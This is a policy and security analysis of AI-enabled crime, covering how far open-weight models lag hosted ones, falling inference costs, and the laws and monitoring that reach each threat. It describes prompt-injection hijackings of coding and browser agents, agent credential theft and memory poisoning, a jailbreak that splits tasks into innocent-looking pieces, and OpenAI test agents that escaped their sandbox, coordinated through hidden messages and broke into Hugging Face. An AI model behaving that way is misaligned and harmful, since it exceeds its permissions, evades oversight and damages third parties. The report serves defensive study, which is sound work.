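Anyone who relies on published models has to wait for them to catch up with the leading hosted ones. Epoch AI estimated the average delay at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, while Casper and colleagues cited earlier work that put it at six to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of up to a year for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

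The differences come partly from the models and partly from the methods. Several evaluators tested the same model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, so their results show how much the method matters.

| Evaluator | Test | Hosted model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | An index of general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
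| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | The simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The first row comes from a calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which looks for the earliest hosted model that scored at least as high as the open-source one. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general than in cybersecurity. UK AISI trusts its short tasks more than its simulated networks because it has many more short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model that stalls in a network lacks hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

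The estimate also depends heavily on the definition of "catching up". For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best hosted model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This gives the four-month average. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be strictly higher, the same data gave six months. The lenient rule is more useful for estimating how soon the danger might arrive, and the strict rule for estimating when it probably has.

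Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also argue against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

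Sources also disagree on whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the performance gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, and that the lag then shrank to four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* later put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Most of the recent estimates for the best open-weight models lie between three and seven months, and differences of a month or two within that range are too small to show that open-weight developers are gaining or losing ground.

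A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. On yaroslavvb's index, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind by that definition, but it scored 51 while the best hosted model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

The July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3 shows the difference between matching an older hosted model and matching the best one. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 got on average about halfway through the 32-step simulated attack on a network of about 20 machines, well behind the most capable US models. UK AISI and CAISI note that four publicly released hosted models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts.

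Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. A criminal willing to rob any small firm can tolerate many failures, as long as they are cheap and nobody traces them, but a spy who wants one particular network can't, especially if defenders are watching it.

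When UK AISI published its estimate of the lag that July, it warned that the estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers the successor to Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model from June. Neither completed the hardest network, and Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. Still, anyone could download a model with that level of skill about five months after it first appeared behind a provider's safeguards.

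### How falling costs shorten a delay

Running a published model costs money even if the model itself is free, and a long automated attack can use many tokens. Some attackers therefore can't afford to use abilities they can already download. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science test for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

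Suppose an attack costs *P* today, a criminal is willing to spend *B*, and costs fall by a factor of *f* each year. The criminal has to wait

*t* = ln(*P* / *B*) / ln(*f*)

years. An attack that costs ten times the criminal's budget will be affordable in about 11 months if *f* is 13. If the ability is so far available only in a hosted model, and an open-weight model takes six months to match it, the two delays together come to 17 months. (This assumes that costs start to fall only once the open-weight model is out.) Keeping weights private or restricting sales of chips can lengthen either delay, but an official who planned around today's prices would expect the protection to last much longer than it will.

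The 13-fold figure is an average, and costs fall faster at first. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of matching a newly reached score initially fell at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Their data covered mathematics, science and games, none of which is much like breaking into a network.

Other methods give much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens to reason.

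| Yearly fall in cost | Wait for an attack that costs ten times the budget |
|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 11 months |
| 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*, high) | 12 months |
| 5-fold (*The Price of Progress*, low) | 17 months |
| About twofold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | Just over 3 years |
| None (Zhu, per completed task) | No end in sight |

The fall in cost for a fixed ability is the relevant measure here, because an attacker wants a particular job done and can choose the cheapest model that does it. The average buyer in Zhu's last measure may be paying for harder reasoning than that job needs. UK AISI's tests also showed a fall in cost. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Those were the easier tasks, though, and the figures use the companies' advertised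 prices.

Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, objected that investors are subsidising AI companies, so prices have fallen further than costs. A criminal who rents machines to run a private model doesn't get that subsidy, so 11 months is probably too short an estimate of the wait. How much too short depends on the size of the subsidies.

These figures all cover the cost of running models. Training costs seem to fall more slowly, judging by the roughly threefold yearly drop between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. A control that forces an attacker to train a model from scratch would therefore delay the attacker longer than one that only makes a finished model expensive to run.

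Even a short delay helps if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners found over 10,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a similar model. But people then have to fix the flaws and distribute the fixes, and the Firefox experiment showed that a published fix can help an attacker until users install it.

### Intent, skill and older models

The cost of building a harmful model indicates who could afford to build one, but not who would want to. Thousands of companies and universities could pay $1 million for malicious fine-tuning, but almost none of them would have any reason to. If the cost fell to $100,000, many more people could afford it, but nobody could estimate the number of new attackers without knowing how many had been held back by money.

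The skill required is just as hard to estimate. The teams behind these estimates were experts who knew which data to use and could tell when a training run was going wrong. A novice with the same budget might waste all of it. Skill also matters after the model is finished, since the criminal still has to get into a real network, move the money and avoid arrest. AI agents that can do engineering work may supply some of the missing skill, which would make estimates based on what human experts needed outdated.

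The lag matters only for harms that require a model near the leading edge, such as finding new flaws in a well-defended browser. A delay of a few months gives the browser's makers time to search for those flaws first. But older models are good enough to impersonate a firm's supplier and steal from the firm, so neither the price of training nor the lag delays that kind of theft.

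## Recorded attacks and what monitoring can see

Recorded cases show who has carried out attacks, while the cost of an attack only indicates who could. The records include both crimes and demonstrations, in which security researchers attack a product to prove it is vulnerable. Demonstrations are often better documented, because the researchers know exactly what they did. But a demonstration doesn't show that any criminal has tried the same attack or made money from it.

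### Criminal hijackings

In July 2025 somebody planted an instruction in Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, telling it to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, traced the instruction to a rogue change to the assistant's code on GitHub. Amazon sent the altered code to customers in an official update, and outside researchers raised the alarm. Amazon said that an error in the planted code had kept it from running and that no customer was harmed. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

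On August 26, 2025, thieves published poisoned versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. On each computer that installed one, the malicious code collected access keys and told any AI coding assistant it found to search the files for more. It then posted the results publicly on GitHub, where users noticed them within hours. The security company GitGuardian counted over 2,000 distinct stolen credentials. Some of the assistants refused to help, and the code could steal many credentials without them, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from hijacked assistants.

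Both attackers tampered with software before targeting the agent. The theft by invoice requires no tampering, only text that an agent will read, and most of the evidence on attacks of that kind shows only attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint found hidden instructions for AI agents on real web pages. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, concentrating on static sites such as blogs and forums and leaving out social media. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also documents injections on live websites. Web searches like these can find planted instructions but can't show whether any agent followed them. They also can't find instructions in private emails or invoices, so they would miss the theft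 by invoice.

Criminals have started selling each other tools for hijacking AI systems. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes sellers on closed forums developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Some of the techniques put the injected instructions in calendar invitations or combined them with malicious online adverts.

An advert is weak evidence that a tool works, since criminals cheat each other. But the trade could matter even if most of the tools are bad. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a small group of dedicated participants accounted for most of the activity, and many of their attacks worked on several models. If someone that skilled packages a successful attack and sells it, buyers can use it without having the same skill.

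Other attackers hijack a firm's AI systems to use the models. Zenity Labs' *New research exposes how threat actors are hijacking AI infrastructure* draws on thousands of real attack attempts that the company's sensors recorded around the world. Some attackers exploited flaws in LiteLLM, software that firms use to send requests to many models. They used the AI systems they reached to power their own operations and to try to attack third parties. If the firm uses a hosted model, the provider's records will show the criminal requests coming from the firm's account, so an investigator who starts with those records will at first suspect the victim.

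### Researchers' demonstrations of hijacking

Researchers have published far more detail about possible hijackings than about actual crimes. The table lists four demonstrations from 2026, each of a weakness that researchers found by deliberately looking for it.

| Published | Target | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| June | Coding agents that read error reports from Sentry, a tool for monitoring software | Run code on a developer's computer |
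| July | Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant | Read the user's email, documents and calendar |
| July | Google's platform for AI agents | Use one compromised agent to take over the others in a project |
| October | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud platform for AI agents | Use one agent to reach the others in the same account and region |

The June attack came from Tenet Security. Muncaster (2026) explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that outsiders can send error reports to many firms' Sentry accounts because the key required is public by design. Tenet wrote a false report containing what looked like Sentry's advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent read the report and ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time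 in tests against more than 100 real targets, using popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

That is about ten times the highest rate in the Arena. The two tests differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that an agent that repairs software is supposed to act on repair suggestions in error reports, while an agent that pays invoices has no reason to follow instructions in an invoice. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't stop the attack. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys, which are potential targets rather than known victims.

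Attackers can hijack an assistant without fooling the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security took control of Claude for Chrome through another browser extension. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a click was genuine, so the other extension could forge one. The assistant would then read the user's private files as if the user had asked. Manifold rated the flaw as more serious when users had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because the theft would be silent. Training the model to distrust strangers' instructions wouldn't fix this, since the forged request came through a channel the assistant had good reason to trust.

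### One agent that exposed the others

Zenity Labs published the AgentCorruption demonstration on October 8, 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports that the researchers built a simple agent on Amazon's platform and asked it in a chat to fetch its own temporary access credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did so, and the credentials also worked on other computers.

The damage this could do depended on the agent's role, the set of permissions attached to its credentials. Amazon's default role covered agents throughout the same account and region, so the researchers could download other agents' source code, read their private conversations and retrieve the keys to services those agents used. The researchers could also call internal agents that were never meant to be public. If a firm had put a customer-service chatbot and a payment agent in one account and region with the default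 role, a stranger chatting with the chatbot could have reached the payment agent.

The researchers also altered other agents' long-term memories, adding an instruction to check a web page the attacker controlled before every reply. Stolen credentials expire within hours, but a planted memory stays until somebody removes it, so a firm that only replaced its credentials would still have a hijacked agent.

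Zenity reported the credentials problem to Amazon on December 25, 2025, and the broad default role on January 12, 2026. In February Amazon made the credentials harder to obtain. The default role was unchanged when Zenity checked on June 22, but by September 29 it no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve stored secrets. Amazon denied that this had been a vulnerability and said the research showed "expected and documented behavior".

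Amazon may be right that the platform worked as documented, but that doesn't help a customer who accepted the default. Stronger evidence that the default was too broad comes from Unit 42, which separately found the same sort of problem in Amazon's starter toolkit for AgentCore. The toolkit automatically created roles with privileges across a customer's whole account. The demonstration on Google's platform had a similar result. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the demonstration began with a single edit permission.

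These cases support least privilege more directly than tests that only count how often a model obeys an attacker. With a narrow role, the same chat would have exposed only one agent. The cases don't show how many firms kept the default role, or whether any criminal found the weakness before Amazon narrowed that role.

### Customers who talk a hosted model into crime

In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

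The group jailbroke Claude by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. The case belongs to a third pattern, in which the attacker is the account holder. The spies neither hijacked someone else's agent nor built or modified a model.

Provider monitoring is well suited to this pattern. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. It had the attackers' requests and the model's replies, which together showed a campaign that was not visible in the individual tasks. It could also see that Claude sometimes failed, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

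Anthropic's account is only one company's description of its own records. The company didn't publish technical details, such as the attackers' network addresses, that would have let other firms look for the same intruders. It could observe what its model did much better than it could judge how much the intrusions harmed the victims. The number of similar campaigns it missed is unknown.

Criminals can make this kind of monitoring harder by buying access from someone else. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller on criminal forums who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another who advertised access to several AI models through one service. The provider then sees the seller's account, or one the seller stole, and has to separate one buyer's requests from another's. The companies Anthropic accused of distillation used resellers in the same way.

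Sophos also noticed that many buyers lacked basic knowledge and asked each other how to set up and use what they had bought. This helps explain the demand for hosted models, since a criminal who struggles to use a purchased key will probably struggle even more to run a large model on rented machines.

### Modified models and criminal chatbots

The main evidence that people build harmful text models is the models themselves. Thousands of published variants no longer refuse harmful requests, but their download pages don't record how people use them.

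The evidence of harm is much clearer for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People fine-tune a published model on abusive images and share the result, and no provider can block requests or close accounts. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted over 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a single month in 2023. It assessed about 11,000 of them and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law.

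Investigators discovered this abuse because the images are themselves illegal and people share them. Someone who comes across one can recognise the crime without knowing which model produced it. But a fraudulent email from a fake supplier looks much the same whether the criminal wrote it alone, asked a hosted chatbot for help or used a private model. Evidence of crime would therefore probably be much better for modified image models than for modified text models, even if criminals used both heavily.

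Some criminal chatbot services are wrappers, meaning software that passes the buyer's requests to somebody else's model, so they aren't evidence that criminals are building their own models. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, which its seller had advertised as a custom-built private AI, relied on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

Several criminal chatbots have been called WormGPT, and they include examples of both threat models. In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two versions. One sent requests to xAI's hosted Grok with hidden instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

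Sellers of criminal chatbots have an incentive to claim that they built their own model, because they can charge more for it and buyers may worry that a hosted provider will keep records of their requests. Counting these chatbots as modified models based on their adverts will therefore overstate how many harmful models are being built. An accurate count would have to establish which model each service uses.

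### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the intruders got in through a malicious dataset that caused the company's servers to run their code. Over a weekend, they collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets on its site. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

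Hugging Face could see that an autonomous system was behind the attack, but not which model. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could break into software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full skill. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

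According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of connected machines.

The intrusion was a case of misalignment and belongs to neither threat in this comparison. No attacker had hijacked the agents, OpenAI had not built them to attack Hugging Face, and nobody had asked them to. The intrusion is still relevant to both threats because it shows that current AI agents can break into a real company's systems without a person directing each step, and an attacker could use that ability.

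OpenAI had several warnings. In May, some agents started leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and an internal team saw this and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the people on call decided the test could continue. On July 5, after the package store had failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff fixed the flaws they knew about and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, but agents found another way out the next day.

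OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. It acknowledges in its report that leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents hadn't understood the significance of the messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the AI evaluation group's staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, the agents used the shared messages to coordinate a hack lasting several days.

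OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. This is plausible, since OpenAI had deliberately left those safeguards off. But people with the authority to stop the test received the earlier alerts and didn't stop it, so another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried leading hosted models, but the work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one.

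The company then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own computers. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model privately also meant the stolen credentials in the records didn't have to leave the company.

Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. It is a good example of how safeguards can hinder defenders, but that isn't necessarily a reason to remove them. Providers can approve known defenders in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident. Advance approval would prevent blocked requests for organisations that apply before they need help, but they would still be sending confidential data to another company.

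Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that, before an attack happens, defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves. That is sensible for a technology company with its own computers. A small firm whose payment agent has been sending money to a thief may lack the machines and staff to follow this advice, and would probably have to rely on a security company.

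### What each party can see

Hugging Face had detailed records of the intruders' actions but couldn't identify the model, while OpenAI had the model's records but took longer to realise that there was a victim. Few investigations of an AI-assisted attack will start with both sets of records.

| Who is looking | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Requests, replies, account details and patterns across customers | Most of the harm to the victim, and any use of a downloaded model |
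| Firm running an agent | What the agent read, which tools it used and what happened | The attacker's preparations, and agents that staff installed without telling anyone |
| Cloud company | Who rented a machine, its network traffic and which credentials accessed what | The requests to a private model on that machine |
| Site that distributes models | Uploads, descriptions, account names and download counts | What people do with a model after downloading it |

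Providers can most easily catch attackers who are their own customers. Indirect prompt injection is harder to catch because the account belongs to an honest firm and most of its requests are ordinary. A provider that filters incoming text may notice an instruction hidden in an invoice, but it won't know whether the account number in a proposed payment belongs to a thief or a new supplier, which the firm can check.

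A firm can only check agents it knows about. O'Reilly says many organisations have an incomplete picture of the agents they use and immature controls over what those agents may do while running. In such a firm, someone in accounts could connect an agent to the company's email and nobody in security would be recording its actions. In Tenet's attack on coding agents, ordinary security software also had nothing suspicious to detect, because each step used permissions the developer had given the agent.

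Even a firm that notices something wrong may not know whether it was an attack. Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which more than half of organisations said an agent had exceeded its permitted scope. Some of those agents may have been following hidden instructions, while others may have made a mistake or, like the assistant that booked gym classes, found an unapproved way to do their job. A firm would need a record of everything the agent had read to tell these apart. Zenity sells products to control agents, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but a firm could easily notice a violation without being able to tell what caused it.

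Cloud companies can help with both threats. In the attack Zenity demonstrated, a cloud company might notice an agent's credentials appearing on an unfamiliar computer. If a criminal rents machines to run a large downloaded model, the cloud company knows who paid and how much computing power they used. However, thousands of legitimate customers rent the same chips, and the company normally cannot see what a customer's private model writes. If a criminal runs a small model on a personal computer, the cloud company has no activity to monitor.

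Of the parties in the table, only sites that distribute models can see a modified model before anyone uses it in a crime. They can search for uploads that advertise missing safeguards and remove those made for abuse, but they can't see how people use a model after downloading it. Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, but that researchers struggle to track where open-weight models spread and how people use them. Nobody can tell from a download count whether a model went to a criminal or a student, and one person may download the same model many times.

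Hugging Face hosts models for download, but this didn't help it identify the model behind the intrusion. It noticed the attack as a victim, through unusual activity on its own servers. It would have been just as uncertain about which model was involved if the intruders had been running one downloaded from its site.

### Why the number of cases can't rank the threats

An attack has to pass through several stages before it becomes a recorded case of a particular kind. Somebody has to detect it, investigators have to work out how the attacker got the AI, and somebody has to publish the result. If *N* attacks take place, the number of recorded cases is

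*R* = *N* × *d* × *i* × *p*,

where *d* is the share that somebody detects, *i* is the share of detected attacks in which investigators identify the source of the AI, and *p* is the share of those that somebody makes public.

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with jailbroken hosted models and another 1,000 with private copies of downloaded ones. Somebody detects 40% of the attacks in each group, and 30% of the identified cases become public. With hosted models, the provider's records allow investigators to identify the source in 90% of the detected attacks. With private models, they can do so in only 5%. The public record would then contain 108 cases involving hosted models and six involving downloaded ones, although the true numbers were equal. (These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

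The bias may be larger than this, because a provider can detect misuse of a hosted model even if the victim never does. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign from its own records. If the spies had used a private model, each victim would have had to notice its own intrusion, and somebody would have had to connect about 30 cases. Published misuse reports come largely from the companies with the most records, so a company that monitors carefully and reports honestly can appear to have the most dangerous product.

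Anyone can count modified models on a public website, so building harmful systems can look common even where there is no evidence of crime. Wrappers that sellers pass off as private models add to that impression. Hijackings may be missing from the record because the affected firm attributed them to a mistake by its AI agent, or covered the loss and told nobody. Demonstrations of hijacking are plentiful partly because researchers can test popular products openly and security companies gain publicity from the results.

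The record therefore supports some conclusions about what has happened, but few about how often. Hijackers have reached real coding assistants, spies have used a hosted model against real organisations, and people have used modified image models to produce illegal material on a large scale. Counting published cases cannot establish which kind of attack is most common, let alone most harmful. The shortage of proven thefts with private text models is especially weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because few would be proven even if they were common.

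Better estimates would start with victims. An insurer or police force could take a random sample of thefts and break-ins, whether or not anyone suspected AI, and investigate each one equally thoroughly. Zenity's sensors work a little like this, because they record an attack without help from whoever supplied the attacker's model. However, they attract only people who are looking for exposed AI systems, so they would miss frauds such as fake invoices.

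Such a study would also need to allow "unknown" as an answer about the source of the AI. Hugging Face correctly gave that answer in its July 16 disclosure and had no better one until OpenAI contacted it.

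## Laws and official powers that reach each threat

A government can act when a developer trains or releases a model, when a firm gives an agent its permissions, or when a criminal tries to get the money. Few rules cover both hijacking and building, because different people have to obey the rules for each. The table lists the main laws and powers as of early December 2026.

| Lever | Status | Reaches hijacking? | Reaches building? | Who escapes |
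|---|---|---|---|---|
| US standards for agent security | Voluntary | Yes | No | Any firm that ignores them |
| Liability of firms that run agents | Mostly general law, in force | Yes, by giving firms a reason to limit agents | No | The thief |
| Developers' duties to secure models and report incidents | In force in California and the EU | Only for very serious harm | Weight theft, in part | Smaller developers and anyone with a private copy |
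| EU duties for people who modify models | In force | No | Only very large modifications | Nearly everyone who removes refusals |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Proposed in the US in 2024 | No | Renting machines for large models | Anyone with enough hardware of their own |
| Export controls on chips | In force | No | Large-scale training abroad | Domestic criminals and users of small models |
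| US review of models before release | Voluntary and unpublished | Barely, since it tests hacking skill | No, since it exempts open-weight models | Open-weight developers |
| Limits on publishing weights | No general US limit; Chinese draft | No | Future models | Holders of existing copies |
| Patching, DNA-order screening, authentication | A mixture of law and good practice | Yes | Yes | Attackers whose targets don't use them |

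### Firms that run agents

The most direct way to prevent hijacking is to get firms to limit what their agents can do. In January 2026 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, reports CAISI's view that security concerns already hinder the use of agents in US government agencies. It proposes one set of standards for companies that develop leading models and another for institutions that use agents. The standards for developers would mainly help against poisoning, and those for institutions against hijacking.

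NIST's standards are voluntary. They would matter more if government agencies wrote them into contracts, or if courts used them to judge whether a firm had been careless with its agent.

Courts and tribunals already hold firms responsible for some of what their AI systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has similarly barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

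Liability adds little incentive in the invoice theft, because the firm that ran the agent is also the victim and already wants to prevent a repeat. It matters more when a hijacked agent harms someone else, for example by leaking customers' records. The firm can still argue that it took reasonable precautions and that the hijacker is to blame. Nobody knows how often that argument will succeed, partly because courts and regulators have not settled what counts as reasonable precautions for agents.

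### What large developers must secure and report

California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger.

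According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these incidents include the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers its model's weights have been stolen therefore doesn't have to report the theft under this provision until someone is hurt or killed. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and investigators may never connect the harm to the theft.

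Hijackings will rarely qualify either. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes AI conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, such as "theft by false pretense". That fairly describes what the payment agent does, but a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft of one invoice payment is far too small.

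California's AI law didn't require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the incident caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. When developers do have to report an incident, they report it to the governor's emergency office, not to the public.

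The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties cover open-weight models too, but they apply to the original provider, who can't supervise a criminal's copy.

Both thresholds miss some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold and about one-seventeenth of California's. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but California's definition doesn't allow this. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, he objected that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection also applies to SB 53, though a threshold spares small developers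 paperwork that few of them could afford.

### The one-third rule

The EU also has to decide when somebody who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation:

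*C*ₘ > *C*ₒ / 3,

where *C*ₘ is the computation for the modification and *C*ₒ is the computation for the original training. Computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change *N*, the number of weights the model uses on each token. The rule therefore comes down to comparing *D*, the number of training tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a modifier would become a provider only after training it on about 4.9 trillion more.

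Removing refusals takes far less computation than that. Dombrowski and colleagues did it with 51 examples. If each example were 1,000 tokens long and the model trained on the set ten times, that would be 510,000 tokens, or about one ten-millionth of the threshold for V3. Refusal ablation needs no further training, so its computation is also negligible.

Even an expensive attempt to add harmful skills could fall below the rule's threshold. Wallace and colleagues assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million for their malicious fine-tuning. At V3's cost per operation, $1 million would buy about 18% of V3's original computation, a little over half of what the rule requires.

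When a modifier can't find out how much computation went into the original model, the guidelines substitute fixed amounts, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The lowest is a third of 10²³ operations, which would cost more than $50,000 at V3's rate, still hundreds of times the price of removing refusals.

The rule has some flexibility because Slaughter and May describe the one-third figure as an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A lawyer could argue that removing every refusal from a very capable model changes its systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ gives little support to that reading, and *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025) adds that a modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification.

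Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. AISI notes that people can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of examples. A threshold low enough to cover such tampering would also cover almost every firm that has fine-tuned a chatbot for its customers. A rule based on a modification's purpose or effect would be better targeted and could bind people who publish uncensored models under their own names, but criminals who download those models would ignore it.

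### Cloud customers, chips and exports

Large models need expensive machines, which gives governments another point of control. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who train very large models. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had asked for the reports.

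Such checks could help identify whoever rents machines to run a model the size of Kimi K3, though they wouldn't show what the model does. They don't cover customers of cloud companies in countries without the rule. They are also almost irrelevant to hijacking, since a hijacker uses the victim's model.

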